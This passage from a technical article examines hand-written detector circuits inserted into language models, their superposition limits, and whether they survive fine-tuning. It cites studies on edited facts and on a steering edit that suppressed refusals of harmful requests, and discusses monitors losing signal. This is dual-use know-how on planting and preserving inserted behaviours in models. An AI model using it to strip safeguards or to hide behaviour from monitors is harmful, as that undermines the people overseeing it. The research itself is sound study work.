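The construction tolerates noise in inactive circuits because their ReLU units stay at zero until the noise crosses a threshold. Neurons used by an active circuit must pass its signal, so they also pass noise. Each additional active circuit adds noise and exposes more neurons to it. Keeping even the worst errors small limits the number of circuits to roughly $D^2/(z^2d^2)$, ignoring logarithmic factors, where $z$ is the number active at once. Doubling $z$ therefore cuts the number of circuits that fit to a quarter.

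*Rotations in Superposition* tests the construction with hand-written weights. It places 557 circuits of four neurons each in a network with 1,000 neurons per layer. Each circuit rotates a two-dimensional vector by a fixed angle at every layer if an on/off signal $\alpha$ is 1, and outputs zero if it is 0. Two ReLU units clean up the signal at each layer:

$$\alpha' = \mathrm{ReLU}(2\alpha - 0.5) - \mathrm{ReLU}(2\alpha - 1.5) .$$

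This pair of units turns any value up to 0.25 into 0 and any value from 0.75 upward into 1. A squared gate also suppresses weak signals, but it exaggerates variation in strong ones, whereas the pair removes that variation.

With one circuit active, all 557 did better than a trivial guess for the first two rotations. With two active, that was true only for the first rotation, and with three, at least one circuit failed immediately. The failures happened mainly because inactive circuits switched on by mistake. Once noise pushed a circuit's on/off signal past 0.25, that circuit added more noise, which switched on others. The formula allows about 62,500 circuits of this size if constants and logarithms are ignored, but fitting even 500 was difficult. Giving each circuit its own neurons would have allowed 250.

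These limits don't explain why two edits failed together in Qwen, which has 4,864 MLP units in each layer. The theory assumes that most circuits are inactive on any given input, but detectors keyed to the same format are all active on every Input/Output query, so more units would not have helped. An engineer also can't use the formula to calculate how many detectors a trained host will hold, because the host's own features add noise at every token.

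The cascade of false activations suggests a precaution for circuits that span several layers. If the condition can be detected early in the network, the engineer can compute the on/off signal once and copy it forward, so that noise in later layers can't switch the circuit on. This wouldn't work for a condition that depends on what those later layers compute.

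## Whether the circuit survives further fine-tuning

After an engineer inserts a detector, someone else often changes the host, for example by fine-tuning it on customer conversations or a new programming language. The checks described so far cover only the host before such changes. Further training can break the detector in three ways. It can change the circuit's own weights. It can change earlier layers, so that the condition no longer produces the activations the key was fitted to. Or it can change later layers, so that the detector still fires and adds its value but the host no longer responds as intended.

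Three measurements distinguish these failures. Comparing the circuit's weights before and after fine-tuning shows whether they changed. Applying the original key to the fine-tuned host's stream vectors shows whether it still separates true cases from false ones. Adding the original value to the stream by hand, at tokens where the detector should fire, shows whether the rest of the host still responds to it.

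### Gradients on a unit that rarely fires

Consider a ReLU unit with key $k$, bias $b$ and value $v$. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output at one token. The gradients on the unit's own weights are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v} = \mathrm{ReLU}(k\cdot x+b)\,g, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial k} = \begin{cases}(v\cdot g)\,x & \text{if } k\cdot x+b>0,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

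A detector gets no gradient if its unit stays below its threshold at every training token, as happens when the condition it detects never occurs in the training data. The same holds for the strict gates in Rivadeneira Quintero's circuits, which are products of ReLUs or step functions. While such a gate is at zero, neither its weights nor the heads and units behind it receive a gradient.

SwiGLU units, the gated units used in Qwen, have no such cutoff. The table shows how the gradients shrink for the construction described earlier, with both input vectors set to $\alpha k$ and $\alpha = 5$. Each figure is a share of the gradient at a full match, for the same $x$ and $g$.

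| Match $s$ | Vector in $W_{\text{gate}}$ | Vector in $W_{\text{up}}$ | Output vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 7.2% | 6.3% | 0.6% |
| 0.236 | 22% | 18% | 4.3% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A match of 0.236 is the typical noise from fifty active features. So on ordinary text the unit adds only about 4% of its value, but its key still gets about a fifth of the full gradient.

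A weight with small gradients can still change a lot during fine-tuning. Most fine-tuning uses Adam, an optimiser that divides each weight's gradient by a running average of its recent size, so a weight with tiny gradients moves about as far per step as one with large gradients. At a learning rate of 0.0001, gradients of random sign move a weight by about 0.01 over 10,000 steps, and gradients that always have the same sign can move it by up to 1.

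A detector in Qwen2.5-0.5B needs input vectors with entries of about 0.04 if fifty features are active. Random movement of 0.01 per entry would raise the noise in its readings by only about 3%. A consistent gradient could replace the input vectors entirely, and such a gradient is likely if the unit's stray output regularly helps or hurts the new task. Under Adam, a gradient of exactly zero produces no movement.

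LoRA is a partial exception to the rule that silent units don't change. It freezes the original matrix and adds a product $BA$, in which $B$ starts at zero and $A$ starts with random entries. The key of a silent ReLU unit can change only through the unit's own row of $B$, which gets no gradient and stays at zero. But if the engineer also applies LoRA to the MLP's output matrix, with a separate $B$ and $A$, the unit's value changes by that $B$ times the unit's column of that $A$. The column is random from the start, so the value shifts as soon as $B$ does, even if the unit never fires.

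### Weight decay

A silent unit can also fade. Weight decay in its usual form (AdamW) multiplies every weight by $1-\eta\lambda$ at each step, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ the decay, whether or not the weight has a gradient. With a learning rate of 0.0001, a decay of 0.1 and 10,000 steps, the fraction left is

$$(1 - 0.0001 \times 0.1)^{10{,}000} \approx e^{-0.1} \approx 0.905 .$$

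If the learning rate falls linearly to zero during training, about 95% remains.

When weight decay shrinks each weight by about a tenth, the circuit's output falls by more than a tenth. A gated unit multiplies contributions from three vectors, so at a full match it adds only 74% of its original value. A ReLU detector with a threshold of 0.8 can lose more, because many training setups exempt biases from decay. Its reading falls from 1 to 0.905 while the threshold stays at 0.8, so the excess drops from 0.2 to 0.105. The value vector shrinks too, which leaves the output at 47% of what it was.

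Some setups add the weight decay term to the gradient before Adam rescales it. In a silent unit, decay is then the only gradient, and Adam turns it into full-sized steps toward zero. An entry of 0.04 would nearly disappear within about a thousand steps. It is worth checking which form of decay the optimiser uses before relying on a silent detector to survive.

### Drift in what the detector reads

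Suppose the key has length 1 and points along its feature's direction, the feature appears with strength 1, and the detector fires above 0.8. If fine-tuning rotates the feature's direction by an angle $\theta$ and the key stays the same, the reading becomes $\cos\theta$, which falls below 0.8 once $\theta$ exceeds 36.9 degrees. Background noise makes the detection rate fall gradually around that angle. The miss rates below include noise from fifty random features, and the last column gives the gated unit's output without noise.

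| Rotation | Reading | Missed at a threshold of 0.8 | Output of the gated unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 20% | 100% |
| 20° | 0.94 | 28% | 88% |
| 37° | 0.80 | 50% | 63% |
| 45° | 0.71 | 65% | 49% |
| 60° | 0.50 | 90% | 23% |

A stronger feature tolerates more rotation. At strength 2, the noise-free reading stays above 0.8 up to 66 degrees.

Whitened keys can be much more fragile, because they start at an angle to the feature. In the earlier example, where the whitened key was 5% longer than the obvious one, its response falls below the threshold once the feature rotates about 23 degrees directly away from the key. For a key that starts 60 degrees from its feature, 6.4 degrees is enough. Rotation in a random direction does far less harm, because in 896 dimensions a random direction is almost always nearly perpendicular to the key.

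Fine-tuning can also shift the whole stream by a constant vector, which changes every reading by the same amount. Lowering the readings by 0.1 has the same effect as raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9, so misses rise from 20% to 34%. Raising the readings by 0.1 increases false firing from 0.035% to 0.15%. Adjusting the bias corrects either shift, but a rotated feature needs a new key.

### Edited facts after fine-tuning

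I found no study that directly tests whether a hand-written or compiled detector inserted into a trained language model survives further training. The closest measurements in language models are of other kinds of edits, such as inserted facts.

In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026) compared 254 combinations of model, editing method, number of edits and fine-tuning method. They inserted up to 10,000 facts with MEMIT, AlphaEdit or MEND, which trains a separate network to produce edits. They then fine-tuned the edited models on commonsense questions or on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. The table gives success rates for 1,000 edits from the ZsRE benchmark, before and after training on the commonsense questions. The adapter column covers LoRA and its variant DoRA.

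| Host and editing method | Before | After adapters | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 99.1% | 84.5–85.3% | 98.7% |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 99.3% | 81.7–84.7% | 99.0% |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 77.9% | 43.5–45.2% | 81.2% |
| GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit | 93.1% | 54.5–55.1% | 24.7% |
| Llama 2 7B, MEMIT | 51.4% | 46.0–46.5% | 10.2% |
| Llama 2 7B, AlphaEdit | 93.2% | 50.5–51.5% | 24.4% |

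Most host models lost many of their edited facts, even though the fine-tuning data was unrelated to those facts. No fine-tuning method was consistently safest. Full fine-tuning barely affected the edits in GPT-J but removed most of them from Llama 2, while adapters did moderate damage in most cases. Some edits that had failed before fine-tuning worked afterwards, which is why one success rate in the table rises. Training on HotpotQA did more damage than training on the commonsense questions.

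The paper's figures are sometimes inconsistent. For GPT-J with 1,000 AlphaEdit edits, the success rates above imply a loss of 0.3% under full fine-tuning, but another table gives 16.9%. The large losses are clear, but differences of a few points deserve little weight. Cheng and colleagues also point out that whether edits survive fine-tuning matters for harmful edits, which a fine-tuned model might inherit from its base model.

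Fine-tuning usually removed AlphaEdit's facts more easily than MEMIT's. With 100 edits in Llama 2, LoRA lowered MEMIT's success rate by 9.7 points and AlphaEdit's by 35.4. Cheng and colleagues suggest that AlphaEdit stores its facts in directions that don't affect the training loss, so fine-tuning can overwrite them. This doesn't quite follow, because the gradient on an output matrix at each token is $g\,x^\top$, where $x$ is the memory key at that token. Plain gradient descent can't change the matrix's response to a memory key perpendicular to all those in the training data. Adam can, because it rescales each weight's update separately.

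Drift in the hosts' activations may also explain the loss of AlphaEdit's facts. AlphaEdit uses only the part of a memory key that remains after the projection, and that part can be small. If it has length 0.2, a drift of 0.05 along it changes the size of the inserted edit by 25%. Cheng and colleagues found that fine-tuning shifted the hosts' activations further than editing had, and in a more consistent direction, but they did not test whether this shift causes the loss.

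Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, compared inserted facts with facts that the model had learned in its original training. They changed 50 facts in GPT-2 XL, using ROME, MEMIT, ordinary fine-tuning of one layer, or MALMEN, a relative of MEND. They then trained the edited model on one of four things:

- 60,000 passages of web text
- 3,000 unrelated facts in the same format as the edits
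- 25,000 film reviews labelled by sentiment
- 10,000 instructions with answers

The training data excluded any example related to the edits. About 80% of the original facts survived editing, and the figure stayed near 80% after each kind of training. The inserted facts mostly survived less often. Those inserted with ROME and MEMIT survived least often on three of the four tasks, and those inserted with MALMEN survived most often overall. But ROME's facts survived better than any other method's when the training data had the same format as the edits. Tests on Llama 3 8B with instruction data gave similar results.

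The comparison is somewhat biased against the inserted facts. Wen and Zhang chose facts about which the model was already very confident, so every new answer competed with a strong old one, while the control facts had no such competing answer. A detector that overrides a strong tendency of the host model, such as repeating the word in an Input/Output prompt, has the same disadvantage.

### Which layers the training changes

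Restricting fine-tuning to certain layers helps separate changes to the edit itself from drift in its inputs. Wen and Zhang placed edits in layer 1 of GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, and then fine-tuned only the layers beyond 10, 20, 30 or 40. The more early layers they froze, the more inserted facts survived. When they trained only the layers after 40, inserted facts survived as often as the original ones, and the original ones did no worse than under full fine-tuning.

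Freezing the early layers keeps the edit's weights and inputs unchanged, so only the later layers can cause a loss. They caused little extra loss in this test, but they may have been unable to cause much, since a network this deep has probably computed its answer well before layer 40.

In a second test, Wen and Zhang placed the edit in layer 10 and trained only five adjacent layers at a time. The edit fared worst when the trained layers were centred on layer 10, which suggests that changes to the edited weights matter. But in Cheng and colleagues' networks, keeping the edited weights intact did not protect the facts. Training only the layers without edits removed more of them than training all layers did.

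The two results are compatible if drift accumulates across layers. Five trained layers can shift the residual stream only by a limited amount, whereas Cheng and colleagues trained every layer except the edited ones. It may also matter that each layer has to change less to learn the new task when all layers are trainable. Neither paper tests this explanation, and the models, edits and training data all differ.

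### A behaviour that returned while the edit stayed

*Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (Glass, Tucker and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that intact weights aren't enough for a circuit to survive fine-tuning. Activation steering changes a model's behaviour by strengthening or weakening one direction in its residual stream. Glass and colleagues built such changes permanently into the weights of five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. One edit suppressed the models' tendency to refuse harmful requests, and the other made their short answers shorter.

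They then fine-tuned all the weights in one of two ways. Supervised fine-tuning ran for 1,024 steps on OpenOrca, a collection of questions and answers. They estimate that 0.1% of its answers are refusals. Reinforcement learning ran for about 420 steps on prompts from a dataset about helpful and harmless assistants, with a reward model scoring the answers. The table shows averages over the five models.

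| | Original | After the edit | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate on harmful requests | 90% | 6% | 61% | 7% |
| Length of short answers, in tokens | 107.8 | 60.7 | 68.6 | 59.4 |

Supervised fine-tuning removed 69% of the first edit's effect. To see whether it had reversed the edit, Glass and colleagues measured how strongly each edited matrix $W$ writes along the steering direction $d$:

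$$\rho = \frac{\lVert d^\top W_{\text{fine-tuned}}\rVert - \lVert d^\top W_{\text{edited}}\rVert}{\lVert d^\top W_{\text{original}}\rVert - \lVert d^\top W_{\text{edited}}\rVert} .$$

$\rho = 0$ means the edit is intact by this measure, and $\rho = 1$ means the matrix writes as strongly along $d$ as it originally did. The mean over all runs was 0.004. Even for refusals after supervised fine-tuning it was only 0.010, and no run exceeded 0.02. Because $\rho$ compares only lengths, it could miss some changes. A second check, which compared the whole weight update with the edit, found that fine-tuning had reversed at most 0.79% of the edit in any run.

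Fine-tuning changed the weights 2.9 times as much along the edited direction $d$ as along random directions, but this change was almost perpendicular to the one that would have undone the edit. The 20 runs showed no significant correlation between how far the behaviour returned and how far the weights did.

This rules out reversal of the edit as the main cause. Glass and colleagues say the model works around the edit, but they did not trace how. Other layers may produce the old behaviour along a different direction, or later layers may respond more strongly to any remaining signal. In a network with an inserted detector, the equivalent failure would be a unit that still fires and writes correctly while the rest of the network counteracts it.

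Glass and colleagues attribute the difference between the two edits to the training data, since OpenOrca contains refusals but few examples that directly oppose short answers. The same supervised fine-tuning raised refusals in unedited models only from 90% to 94%, so it restored an existing behaviour and didn't simply teach all models to refuse. But Glass and colleagues did not vary the number of refusals in the data. Results also differed widely between models: Llama 3 8B kept 56% of the refusal edit's effect, while SOLAR 10.7B kept none of the effect of either edit. The two training methods used different data, so the results don't show that reinforcement learning preserves edits better than supervised fine-tuning.

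A detector that suppresses something the host already does most resembles the refusal edit. Glass and colleagues suggest that suppressed behaviour may return easily because the model still has the circuits for it. Fine-tuning may be less likely to undo a detector that adds a new behaviour, unless the training data pair its condition with a different response.

### Hand-written networks under further training

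The only direct test of hand-written weights under further training involves whole networks. Lehmann (2026), in *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents*, had language models write all 57,289 weights of small networks that play puzzle games. He then trained 18 of these networks with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Some runs rewarded only completing a level, while others also rewarded progress toward completion.

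| Training method | Success on held-out levels |
|---|---|
| None (as written) | 50% |
| Standard PPO | 1% |
| PPO with limits on what can change | 8–10% |
| Gradient descent with very small steps | 22–25% |

Standard PPO had ruined the networks by the first checkpoint, when the weights had moved by only about 0.01% overall. The success rate had fallen to 4%. Random changes of the same size lowered it to 6%, so almost any change that large would have broken these networks, and the direction of PPO's changes was not particularly harmful.

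Much of the fragility came from the 97% of weights that had to be exactly zero. Adding random noise of one ten-millionth of each matrix's typical weight lowered the success rate from 51% to 31%. When Lehmann added the noise only to the nonzero weights, the rate was 45%. The networks also run one block of layers 128 times per move. If each pass enlarged an error by 10%, the error would be about 200,000 times as large after the last pass.

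A one-layer detector has no such loop. Changing its key by 0.01% in the worst direction would change the reading in the earlier Qwen example by less than 0.1%. Lehmann's result is more worrying for circuits that rely on exact cancellation, very large weights or many steps in sequence, such as the arithmetic circuits described earlier.

Fine-tuning still damaged the networks when their weights were designed to tolerate noise. Lehmann asked GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol for weights that could withstand noise of 0.1%, and they largely succeeded. But PPO's first update was 10 to 100 times as large on these networks as on the standard ones. Their average success fell from 48% to 10%, compared with 4% for the standard networks after their first update.

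The written networks worked from the start on only three or four of the six games, so few of the games contribute to these results. PPO also learned little on these games from any starting point, and networks trained from random weights stayed at 2% or below with either kind of reward. Lehmann did not try supervised fine-tuning, the kind of training a language model with a detector is most likely to undergo.

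### Protecting the circuit during training

Five protections are available, and none covers all three failures with certainty.

| Protection | Circuit's weights | Drift in its inputs | Changes in later layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze the circuit | Prevents change | No protection | No protection |
| Freeze the circuit and all earlier layers | Prevents change | Prevents drift | No protection |
| Train on examples of the condition | Allows change | Discourages harmful drift | Discourages harmful changes |
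| Penalise drift along the key | No protection unless also frozen | Limits drift on sampled inputs | No protection |
| Re-fit the circuit afterwards | Repairs damage | Repairs damage | Only if the host still responds to the value |

Freezing the circuit takes little compute but is easy to get wrong. A unit's three vectors are rows and columns of much larger matrices, and training software usually freezes whole matrices. Freezing all three MLP matrices of one layer in Qwen2.5-0.5B would fix about 13 million weights to protect 2,688. If only the gradients of those 2,688 weights are set to zero, AdamW still decays the weights. The simplest solution is to save the three vectors and write them back after every step. This prevents only the first failure, and results from Glass and colleagues and from Cheng and colleagues suggest that the other two can be enough to make an edit fail.

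Freezing every layer up to the circuit gives a much stronger guarantee. In a transformer, the residual stream at a given layer depends only on the input text, the embeddings and the earlier layers, so if none of these change, the detector gives exactly the same reading on the same text after training as before. The freeze also has to cover the normalisation scales and the attention part of the circuit's own layer. Wen and Zhang's results on GPT-2 XL are the best evidence for this protection, although they concern inserted facts.

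If the layers before the detector are frozen, its position determines how much of the network can still learn. With a detector that reads the stream at layer 6 of 24, three-quarters of the layers can still learn, but at layer 20 very few can. This is a reason to place the detector at the earliest layer where the host clearly represents the condition it detects. Even if its readings on old text stay identical, the detector could still fire falsely on new kinds of text, such as a prompt format that the host receives only after fine-tuning.

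Training on examples of the condition is the only one of the five that acts directly on the final behaviour. If the loss rewards the intended response, gradient descent favours preserving it, whichever layer would otherwise have broken it. The examples should include near misses and ordinary text, so that the loss also penalises opening the gate when the condition is absent. The evidence is indirect. In the two-task experiment by Skianis and Likas, replaying the first task's examples made sequential fine-tuning roughly ten points more accurate, but the host had learned the first task by gradient descent too, so the experiment didn't test a hand-written circuit.

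These examples also open the gate, so the unit receives its full gradient and its weights start to change. Other parts of the host may then learn the same behaviour, making the circuit redundant. The answers would still be right, but a separate program that monitors the detector's signal might no longer get a meaningful reading. Freezing the unit while training on the examples keeps its weights fixed, and removing the circuit afterwards, as in the earlier check, shows whether the rest of the host has learned the behaviour.

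To penalise drift along the key, the engineer adds a term to the training loss. Let $x_0$ be the stream vector that the host produced at a token before fine-tuning, $x$ the vector it produces now, and $w$ a fixed copy of the key:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \beta\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[(w\cdot x - w\cdot x_0)^2\bigr] .$$

The engineer needs to save only one number per token, $w \cdot x_0$. The penalty leaves the other 895 dimensions of the stream free to change, so it restricts training far less than freezing does. If it keeps the typical change in readings to 0.05, the noise for the Qwen detector rises by only about 2%. The penalty protects the readings only on inputs similar to the sample, and an average can hide a large change on a rare case, so the sample needs many true cases and near misses.

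Nobody seems to have tested this penalty on an inserted detector. The nearest experiment is Lehmann's limited version of PPO, which penalised networks for choosing different moves from the original and ended at 8% to 10% success. It also changed only the nonzero weights and delayed training the network, so the penalty's separate effect is unknown. A penalty on the host's final predictions for inputs that meet the condition could also cover later layers, in the same way as training on examples.

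Re-fitting repairs any damage to the circuit after fine-tuning. The engineer switches the circuit off, runs the fine-tuned host on the saved examples, and computes a new key, threshold and value with the original procedure. Results from Li and colleagues suggest this could work. When they reran ten editing programs on five independently trained vision transformers, the new edits kept between 83% and 110% of the original gain on average. They did not test a fine-tuned host, which should be an easier case.

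Lehmann also asked language models to repair game networks that PPO had failed to train successfully. Astra and Sol raised the networks' success rates from at most 3% to between 27% and 96%, while further PPO training reached at most 1%. In nearly every case they changed more than 99.9% of the weights, so they in effect wrote a new network. Re-fitting a detector inside a language model is harder because the rest of the model must stay unchanged.

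A new key won't help if later layers have learned to counteract the value. The engineer can test for this first by adding the newly measured value to the stream by hand. Re-fitting also leaves the host without a working detector until someone notices the failure, and it requires access to the fine-tuned weights. When a company releases a model for others to fine-tune, its engineers usually can't access those weights, so they can only choose a robust design beforehand and supply the re-fitting script, examples and tests with the model.
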